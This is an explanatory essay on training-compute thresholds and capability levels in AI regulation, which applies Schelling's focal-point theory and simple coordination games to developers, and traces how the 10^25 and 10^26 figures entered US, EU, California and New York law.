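# Compute thresholds and capability levels as focal points in AI regulation

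## Training compute, capability levels and what a threshold does

Governments and AI companies decide which AI models need special precautions partly by setting thresholds. Some thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. Other thresholds are based on dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but a compute threshold may still be worth having if it works as a focal point, an option that people converge on because it stands out and each expects the others to pick it.

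### Counting operations

An operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The usual abbreviation, FLOP, stands for floating-point operation. Floating point is the format in which computers store numbers of very different sizes. The legal definition on the *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

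Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. It differs from chip speed, which is the number of operations per second, so a small cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a month.

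For most language models, anyone who knows two facts about the model can estimate its training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. The training program then uses about four more to work backwards through the model and find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those N should be the number in use.

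Training a model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated what it cost in 2024 to train a model that reached each legal threshold. Clark assumed an Nvidia H100 chip that does about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, or about 145 days on 10,000 chips, and cost $69 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave roughly $104 million. The European threshold of 10^25 came out at about $10 million, and the hypothetical model above would have cost around $6 million. Clark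 thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run at the time, while many had spent $10 million, so the tenfold gap between the thresholds made a large difference to which companies they covered.

### From pretraining to answers

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

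Researchers measure the result with pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which expresses how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Researchers repeat this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 100 per cent would score zero. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's internal code, which corresponds to a typical probability of about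 37 per cent for the right token.

Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the reinforcement learning stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Researchers measure pretraining loss on the raw model, so it does not reflect any of this later training.

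The omission is large. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's published losses barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. Pretraining has since picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

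Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, also takes compute. Producing a token requires only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per parameter. For the model with 10^11 parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, so it would take 30 billion such answers to match the compute used in training. A popular model can reach that number. More important for regulation, a developer can get better answers by using more compute at inference, either by letting the model reason at length or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of working, that answer takes about 50 times as much compute, but training compute does not change. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that developers could therefore shift compute from training to inference and produce an equally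 capable system that counts as smaller when measured by training compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows how much this matters in practice. The research group fitted trend lines to four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. The best fit had a separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. Reasoning models differ from their predecessors in both post-training and the compute used to answer, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

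### Why more compute has tended to mean more capability

With all those qualifications, training compute has been a decent guide to what a model can do. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and they call the regularity a scaling law. In its simplest form it is a power law,

L = αC^(−β)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and α and β constants that researchers fit to a set of training runs. If β were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the loss by about 0.89, and the next factor of ten would do the same again. Each step down costs ten times as much as the last. The law also holds only if the developer increases parameters and data in sensible proportion, since a huge model with too little text wastes much of its arithmetic. Developers have paid the rising price all the same: the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year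 between 2010 and May 2024.

Loss is a technical score, though, and regulators care about abilities, which do not track loss as neatly. Early models in the GPT-3 series could hardly add, subtract or multiply until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which hides steady improvement until the whole answer is right. They may well be right about measurement, but that is less comforting for safety, because many real outcomes are also all-or-nothing, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

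Some dangerous models are also small. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Specialised scientific models can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them. The strongest general models are not all far above the legal thresholds either. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the total includes post-training.

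More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, but the claim shouldn't be much stronger than that. A tenfold difference in training compute is a good indicator of which general-purpose model is more capable when the models come from the same period and were built with similar methods, but a much weaker one across years and methods.

### Two kinds of line

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act therefore uses training compute as a proxy for what a model can do.

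Training compute is a practical proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is still time to prepare, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Caputo (2025) adds that large training runs have needed scarce resources, chiefly compute and energy, so a regulator who tracks them can see who is scaling up and make a rough forecast of the models that will result.

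A capability level is a described degree of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards once a model reaches it. The 2023 US order warned of models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That description would serve as a capability level if a developer promised not to release any model that fits it until the developer had put particular protections against theft and misuse in place. Several companies have written tiers of this sort into their safety policies.

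A capability level targets the harm much more directly than a compute threshold does. It would cover a small, cleverly trained model that a compute threshold missed, and exclude a large model that was no use to a weapon-maker. But someone has to test whether a given model has reached the level. Most of these tests can't be run until the model exists, and a dangerous ability may appear only after further fine-tuning or better prompting. Competent evaluators can also disagree about what "substantially" means when they look at the same results.

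### Triggers and ceilings, rules and standards

Thresholds also differ in what happens when a developer crosses them. Some, like the EU's, are triggers, which impose duties on the developer. Under the EU's rules, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may continue building it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues for using compute in this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer inspection. On that view, setting the threshold at the wrong level does limited damage. If it is too low, some harmless models are inspected unnecessarily, and if it is too high, some risky ones escape inspection.

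A ceiling is a limit that nobody may cross, at least until some condition is met. Some proposals would add a high compute threshold beyond which all development stops, with exceptions for, say, an international safety consortium or a model with strong evidence of safety. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed ceilings based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan summarises the idea, developers would adopt "common limits" and promise not to pass each one until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do. Where a ceiling is set matters much more, because a mistake can halt useful work or allow the system that the limit was meant to prevent.

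In road traffic law, the weight above which a lorry driver needs a different licence is a trigger, and the speed limit is a ceiling.

The speed limit also illustrates the distinction lawyers draw between rules and standards. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright-line rule, fixed in advance, which the driver, the police officer and the judge can apply knowing only how fast the car was going. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, a legal test whose content is worked out case by case. What counts as reasonable care depends on the fog, the state of the brakes and whether children are coming out of school, and the driver may learn exactly what was required only in court. The speed limit penalises a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road at noon, but not a reckless one doing 45 in thick fog. A court applying the standard would in principle decide both cases correctly, provided it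 has the facts and judges them well.

A compute threshold is about as close to a bright-line rule as AI regulation comes, although developers and regulators can still argue over which operations count toward the total. Negligence law already applies a standard of reasonable care, under which a court asks, among other things, whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A court could treat heavy training compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen it, but the compute figure would not decide the case by itself. Capability levels are harder to classify because they are set in advance, like rules, but applying them can take as much judgement as applying a standard.

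No traffic engineer could prove that a speed limit of 50 is right and 48 is wrong. The limit is useful partly because every driver can see it on the sign and knows that the others have seen it too. A threshold based on the number of training operations, or on a tier of dangerous capability, could be useful for the same reason, even if the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Whether it is useful in this way matters most for ceilings among competing developers, because a company that stops at the ceiling while its rivals continue loses its position and may not make anyone safer.

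## What makes a line a focal point

Before 1960, most game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide) dealt with contests like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player does well to be unpredictable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied situations in which people gain by being predictable to one another. He began with puzzles, but he wanted to know how enemies keep a war limited when they can hardly negotiate.

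### Meeting without talking

In the best known of these puzzles, two people must meet in New York City on a given day, but they have not agreed on a place or time and cannot contact each other. Any place will do as long as both choose it. Most respondents, who lived around New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all respondents chose noon. Other puzzles worked the same way, with a prize for giving the same answer as everyone else.

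| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Split $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

Two people drawn from this sample would both have ticked the top left square about a third of the time, compared with a one in sixteen chance of matching on any square if they had ticked at random.

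Schelling thought a focal point had to be conspicuous and preferably unique. He tested this with maps on which two parachutists had to find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads chose four different ones. On a map with several houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

Focal points also depend on what people know. In an interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Schelling explained that New England students of the 1950s mostly attended single-sex colleges and often took the train to New York to meet their dates, and all those trains went to Grand Central. Later students almost never named Grand Central as a meeting place. Similarly, 10^26 operations can be a focal point only for people who have heard of it.

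The money puzzle is the most similar of these to choosing a compute threshold. All but three of the 41 answers were powers of ten, so people looked for round numbers, but only 12 chose a million. Roundness ruled out almost every amount but still left several candidates, and people would have needed something else, such as precedent, to settle on one.

### When the players want different answers

People usually care which answer they agree on. In another game, Schelling offered players A and B a prize if they named the same side of a coin. Two heads paid A $3 and B $2, and two tails paid A $2 and B $3. Although heads paid B less, 15 of 22 Bs chose it, as did 16 of 22 As. In a three-player version, each player held one of the letters A, B and C, and all three had to write the letters in the same order to win. The player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Fourteen of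 the 16 people holding C wrote ABC, which put them last. They could not expect the others to write any other order.

In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a joint tax bill of $25 without conferring. Most offered shares in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most people in both income groups chose an even split. Some allowance for children might have been fairer, but neither player could guess which allowance the other had in mind. Rivals could have the same problem settling on an AI threshold adjusted for a model's purpose, data and safeguards if no common authority made the adjustments.

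Unlike the players in the puzzles, AI developers and governments can talk to each other. Schelling argued that conspicuous outcomes keep much of their influence in open negotiation. Each side would usually accept any of a range of deals rather than none, and each suspects this of the other. A negotiator who makes a concession therefore needs a stopping place that the other side will recognise. Someone who drops a demand from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, while someone who drops to 49 looks likely to concede more. The argument for the stopping place can be as thin as "If not here, where?" When governments negotiated contributions to the United Nations relief agency UNRRA in the 1940s, they considered many formulas and ended with 1 per cent of gross national product. This was the obvious choice but hardly a neutral one, because the United States had wanted it from the start.

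### Why limits in war are differences of kind

The main powers that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other in battle, though they had little chance to discuss the matter while fighting. Schelling asked what limit they could have settled on other than "no gas", which needed no interpretation. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these limits might have been sensible, but each side would have had to guess which one the other was observing, and a wrong guess could have ended all restraint.

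Schelling found the same pattern in other wars. In Korea, the 38th parallel and the river on the northern border gave the armies recognisable places to stop, and the United States used no atomic weapons, which was easier to recognise than a cap on their size would have been. In Indochina, the Americans gave the French equipment but no troops. Schelling argued that even an artificial distinction works if both sides recognise it. An economist could call this one artificial because equipment and manpower substitute for one another, but in Schelling's view, sending a few soldiers would have left the enemy guessing how many more would follow.

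Schelling suggested an exercise to test whether a limit is a focal point. Several people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize if they all write the same thing. He predicted that anyone who proposed something other than a simple limit would match few of the others. He also warned that such a limit is fragile. Once a country had used a nuclear weapon in one limited war, both sides would find it much harder to rely on the taboo in the next.

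By this reasoning, a compute threshold is at a disadvantage as a focal point because training compute is a matter of degree. A model trained with 10^26 operations is not different in kind from one trained with 9 × 10^25. A ban on all training runs of a certain type would be closer to Schelling's "no gas". Schelling allowed that a parallel of latitude could serve when no more natural line was available, and a power of ten is about as good a candidate. But 10^27 is just as round as 10^26, and a developer that has passed one power of ten has no obvious place to stop before the next, which is ten times as much compute.

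Capability levels look more distinct than compute thresholds, since helping a novice build a weapon sounds like a difference in kind. But a model may go from slightly useful to very useful over several versions, and then evaluators also have to choose a cutoff on a continuum.

### Focal points, conventions, commitments and fences

In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. The New York puzzle has thousands of equilibria, since any place will do if both people go there. An equilibrium is a focal point if a noticeable feature leads each person to expect the others to choose it, and to believe the others expect the same of them. In Schelling's words, each person is guessing "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do". The feature need not affect anyone's payoff, but there must be more than one equilibrium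 to choose from.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation. In *Convention* (1969), which built on Schelling's work, the philosopher David Lewis argued that people keep to such a pattern because they expect others to, and would rather conform if the others do. Two strangers who find each other at Grand Central once have used a focal point. If they keep meeting there every month, they have a convention, and their past meetings now make the place stand out.

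A binding commitment changes what someone can do or the consequences of doing it, as when a company signs a contract to pay its rivals a billion dollars if it trains past some limit. A focal point changes only what people expect. The two are easy to confuse when a line appears in a treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical weapons in war, and the European countries that fought the Second World War had signed it. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling denies that this explains why they did not use gas. The treaty gave both sides a line they could choose to keep, and they had reason to keep it because breaking it risked retaliation in kind.

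The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to slippery slopes in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). In his example, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that removes 1 per cent of his reluctance to murder. Gandhi might reasonably accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money. But each pill would make him slightly less reluctant to murder, and so readier to take the next. He would do better to bind himself, before taking the first pill, to a stopping point such as 95 per cent of his original reluctance, which Alexander calls a Schelling fence.

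A fence can protect a person from their own later choices even when there is no rival. A developer that writes a capability level into its policy well before it has a model near that level has a fence, even if no other company has read the policy. If its rivals adopt the same level because each expects the others to, the level is also a focal point. A fence also depends on committing in advance, so Gandhi has no fence if he picks a new number after each pill, even if the numbers are round.

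### What the experiments found

Schelling's evidence was informal, and he called his own sample unscientific. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) and related papers tested the idea under controlled conditions. According to *Focal Points* (Janssen, 1998), the researchers asked people to name a car manufacturer, a mountain, a year and so on. Some participants were trying to match a partner, and others were just giving an answer. The researchers scored each question with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly drawn participants gave the same answer. Among people trying to match, the index was 0.80 for car manufacturers, 0.79 for mountains and 0.51 for years. People who were just giving an answer matched much less often.

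People trying to match answers might say the first thing that comes to mind, which the researchers call primary salience. They might instead guess what will come to the other person's mind (secondary salience), or look for a rule that would pick out one answer if both people followed it (Schelling salience). Primary salience can't be the whole explanation, because people trying to match did better than those who weren't. The number puzzle illustrates the search for a rule. Schelling's respondents wrote all sorts of numbers when they were just asked to write one, but many chose 1 when asked to match, which is not a common favourite but is the smallest positive whole number.

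Mehta and colleagues also tried to predict the answers in advance, because anyone can call an answer salient after people have chosen it. They used ten games in which players had to assign objects, and proposed three rules that people might follow. The rules implied an answer in eight of the games, and that answer was the most common one in seven of them. In the other two games the players coordinated almost as well, so they must have found clues that the researchers had not thought of. People seem to be better at finding focal points than theorists are at predicting them, which is a reason to be wary of anyone who predicts that a particular AI threshold will be one.

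A clue is also useless if the other person has not noticed it. Janssen illustrates this with an example from the game theorist Michael Bacharach. Two people must pick the same block out of ten. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain that a careful observer can see. If both players choose yellow, they have a one-in-two chance of matching. If both notice the wavy grain, they could match every time by choosing that block. But a player who notices it should choose it only if the chance that the partner has noticed it too is above one-half. A technically superior measure of AI progress has the same weakness if few people outside the leading companies understand it.

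All of these players had the same interests. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) also tested players whose interests differed. In one game, described in their web appendix, participants imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student, with each having to choose one of two Chicago skyscrapers. When both players earned the same amount wherever they met, the more famous building helped most pairs coordinate. When each player earned more at a different building, the building's fame helped much less and pairs often failed to coordinate, even when the difference in earnings was minute.

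This departs from Schelling less than it seems to, because his own figures show the same pattern. In the plain coin puzzle, 36 of 42 people chose heads, so two people drawn at random would have matched 75 per cent of the time. In the version that paid $3 and $2, the choices of the As and Bs imply a match only 58 per cent of the time. In game theory, the benchmark for players who get no help from labels is the mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between heads and tails. In the $3 and $2 game, A would choose heads three times in five and B twice in five. They would match 48 per cent of the time, so the label "heads" raised the match rate by 10 percentage points even though the players' interests differed.

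Raising the stakes does not seem to fix this. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that players with equal payoffs relied more on the label as the prize grew. With unequal payoffs, coordination did not change with the size of the prize and stayed close to the mixed equilibrium. Developers rarely have equal payoffs. A company about to begin a larger training run loses more from a low limit than one that is years from needing such a run. But developers can talk, watch each other and try again, which are advantages the laboratory players lacked. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that developers would fail to agree, but good evidence that an obvious number will not by itself settle a real difference of interests.

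### Two developers at a line

A simple game shows when a line can help. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold at the line or cross it. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A crosses** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best when both hold, but one that holds while its rival crosses gets nothing, and that risk is the reason to cross. Suppose A thinks that B will hold with probability p. A's expected payoff is 4p from holding and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from crossing. Holding is therefore better for A when p is above 2/3.

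There are two equilibria, one in which both developers hold and one in which both cross, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A puts the chance that B will hold at 60 per cent, holding is worth 2.4 and crossing 2.6, so A crosses. If a well-known line raises that estimate to 75 per cent, holding is worth 3 and crossing 2.75, so A holds, even though neither company has become more responsible or more afraid of punishment.

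More rivals make this harder. Suppose there are six developers, and any one of them crossing the line spoils the outcome for everyone who holds. Each developer then needs to be two-thirds sure that all five others will hold. If they decide independently, each of the five must be about 92 per cent likely to hold.

If the lone crosser's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company past the line would win most of the market, crossing gives 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p from holding for every possible p. Each developer therefore crosses even if it is certain that the other will hold, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It has only one equilibrium, so there is nothing for a focal point to select, and a clearer line would not change what the developers do.

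Enforcement can make the better choice depend on the rival again. Suppose an inspector penalises anyone who crosses, and the expected penalty is f, allowing for the chance of escaping detection. Holding is now better when p is above 2 − f. If f is 1 or below, crossing is still better. If f is 1.5, holding is better when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold, so a visible line is useful again. If f is above 2, holding is better whatever the rival does, and a focal point is no longer needed. A focal line is most useful when enforcement exists but is too weak to deter crossing by itself.

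Rivals can sometimes enforce a line themselves, as the armies in Europe did with gas. If the two developers play this game repeatedly, each may respond to the other's crossing by crossing in every later round. The developer that crosses first then gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so holding is worthwhile if each round matters at least a third as much as the round before. This works only if each developer can see what the other has done and there is a next round worth playing. A developer that expects one crossing to give it a permanent lead has no such reason to hold.

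### Which coordination problem a line is for

People who call an AI threshold a focal point can have different problems in mind, and the parties' interests conflict more in some than in others. Legislatures face the easiest problem, which is close to pure coordination. A legislature drafting an AI law gains little from choosing 2 × 10^26 operations when a neighbour has chosen 10^26, and companies would rather keep one set of records than two. Several lawmakers have reused 10^26, but reuse alone doesn't prove that they were coordinating, because a drafter may copy a number just to avoid inventing one.

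A regulator and the companies it regulates also benefit from a shared expectation about where duties begin, since both have to hire staff and plan tests. Their interests differ over where the line should be, but a legal penalty gives each company a reason to follow the rule whatever it expects the others to do. Focal points matter more where the law is vague. If a statute requires only reasonable care, inspectors and companies may come to treat some familiar number as the point at which reasonable care requires outside testing.

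A developer's decision whether to slow down depends on whether crossing the line alone has a payoff of about 3 or about 5. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, and the companies may not know either. This uncertainty is worse between states, because a government may see a lead in AI as a matter of national survival and can hide a military project more easily than a company can hide a commercial one.

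Success with one of these problems is poor evidence of success with another. If ten legislatures adopted 10^26 as a reporting threshold, that would not show that any developer would stop there.

### Law as a focal point

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) and the book *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams developed the idea that law can supply focal points. People are usually thought to obey the law because they fear punishment or accept its authority. McAdams adds that a law can also shape what people expect of each other. He gives the example of a bystander who starts directing cars at a blocked junction. The bystander cannot punish anyone, but a driver who sees the signal to stop also sees that the crossing driver has the signal to go, so driving on would risk a crash. Bans on smoking in public places can work similarly, with very little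 policing. Neither the smoker nor the person who objects wants a scene, and the ban makes it clear that the smoker is expected to give way.

In one of Schelling's games, two people had to agree on how to divide $16 that one had lost and the other had found. A mediator with no power over either of them suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 respondents wrote down those figures.

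McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested the theory in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005). They used a game in which each player wants the other to back down and both do badly if neither does. When a third party's message pointed to one outcome, that outcome became more likely, even when the players could see that a random device had picked the message. The results of Crawford and colleagues were less encouraging, but their players, who also had conflicting interests, had only a building's fame to guide them. The difference suggests that a public announcement can succeed where a familiar label fails, which would favour a threshold set in statute over one that is only customary among engineers.

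The theory applies only where people want to avoid a clash or a mismatch, so it does not apply to the version of the developers' game in which a developer always does better by crossing the line. The law must also be specific enough to single out one course of action, and people must know that the others have heard of it. Existing practice may also lead people to expect something different from what the law says. On many motorways, for example, traffic settles a little above the posted limit, and drivers base their expectations on the cars around them.

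## How 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen and copied

The US government first used 10^26 operations as a stopgap. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define which AI models and computing clusters companies would have to report to the government. Until the Secretary defined them, the reporting requirement would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Companies training such models had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of safety tests.

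Biden set two other interim thresholds in the same passage. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein, was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Companies also had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Using Clark's 2024 chip figures, that is about 50,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 training run in about a month.

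The order doesn't explain any of these numbers. Markus Anderljung and co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies had already used the general one, 10^26, as an example of a possible threshold in July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the strongest model on the market at the time of the order, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That is a fifth of the threshold, so the order probably covered no existing general-purpose model. But at the rate training compute was growing, the largest models would exceed the threshold within a year or so. This suggests the threshold was meant to inform officials about the next generation of models without making them process reports on the current one.

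The biological threshold was much closer to the compute used to train existing models. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM had 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND formula, six times the threshold of 10^23. The order did not apply to Chinese developers, but an American company building a similar model would have had to report it.

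In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that kept the 10^26 threshold for models. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. By then lawmakers elsewhere had started using the number.

### The European Union tries 10^26 and settles on 10^25

Europeans were the first to borrow the 10^26 threshold. On 28 November 2023, 29 days after Biden signed the order, the presidency of the EU Council, which represents the member states, sent them a draft compromise on general-purpose AI. Under this draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), regulators would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations. They would also presume that a model had a significant impact on the European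 market if it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, regardless of its training compute.

Eight days later, the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) of 6 December lowered the threshold for the presumption tenfold to 10^25, specified that the compute was "cumulative", and dropped the business-user test. The drafters evidently worked fast, because the clause that was now point (b) still covered models with capabilities "equivalent to those of points a) and b)" and so referred to itself. By 7 December, negotiators had provisionally agreed on the 10^25 threshold, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

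The best available account of the reason for the change is second-hand. In *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a news report reposted on techcom.pages.dev, the European Commission suggests that the aim was to capture the current generation of frontier models. It also maintains that lawmakers never considered whether the threshold would capture particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, since anyone trying to capture the current frontier models would presumably ask which models those were. But the stated aim does fit the change. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed it, while 10^25 would capture it by a factor of two.

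Nobody outside the companies knew the true figures, and experts disagreed about how many models the line would cover. In *Statement AI Act Trilogue*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) objected on 9 December that 10^25 was too high, because as far as he knew only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it. Clark complained of nearly the opposite problem in March 2024, predicting that the EU would have to regulate far more models than it expected. He guessed that Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, was already over the line.

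In the final Act, Article 51 keeps 10^25 as a presumption. It works as follows:

1. A provider whose model crosses the line, or is certain to, must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. It has to show something about the model. It gains nothing by arguing that 10^25 is the wrong number.
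3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category and the extra duties apply.
4. The Commission may also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, and the 10,000 business users from the November draft reappear there as one of them.

The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The November draft would have used implementing acts instead, which give national governments more say, and the Council presidency told member states that it might have to concede the point to Parliament. The Act's preamble describes the figure as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as technology and industry change. The rules for general-purpose models have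 applied since August 2025.

### California rejects a size test, then adopts one

California's legislature took up the American number in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the $100 million floor would have stayed.

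The two main thresholds, compute and cost, were nearly equivalent at the time. Clark estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million. As chips improve, though, the same number of operations costs less, so a bill that requires both conditions gradually exempts more models that exceed 10^26 operations but fall below the cost threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, raising two objections that a different threshold would not have resolved. He wrote that by looking only at the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so even basic functions would face strict rules if a large model performed them.

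Yet exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Unlike the definition he had rejected, this one set no minimum compute cost, so on paper it relied even more heavily on size.

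SB 53 imposed much lighter duties than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down, and developers who failed could have been taken to court. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents and report serious incidents. Newsom's objection to a crude test had much more force against SB 1047, because covering a harmless model by mistake could have exposed its developer to a lawsuit. Under SB 53, the same mistake leads to an unnecessary report. An expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had also concluded that compute was a useful if imperfect criterion, best combined with others.

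### From California to other legislatures

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or one derived from such a model by distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers amend the act, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the $100 million test and the distillation clause but kept the 10^26 threshold. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's.

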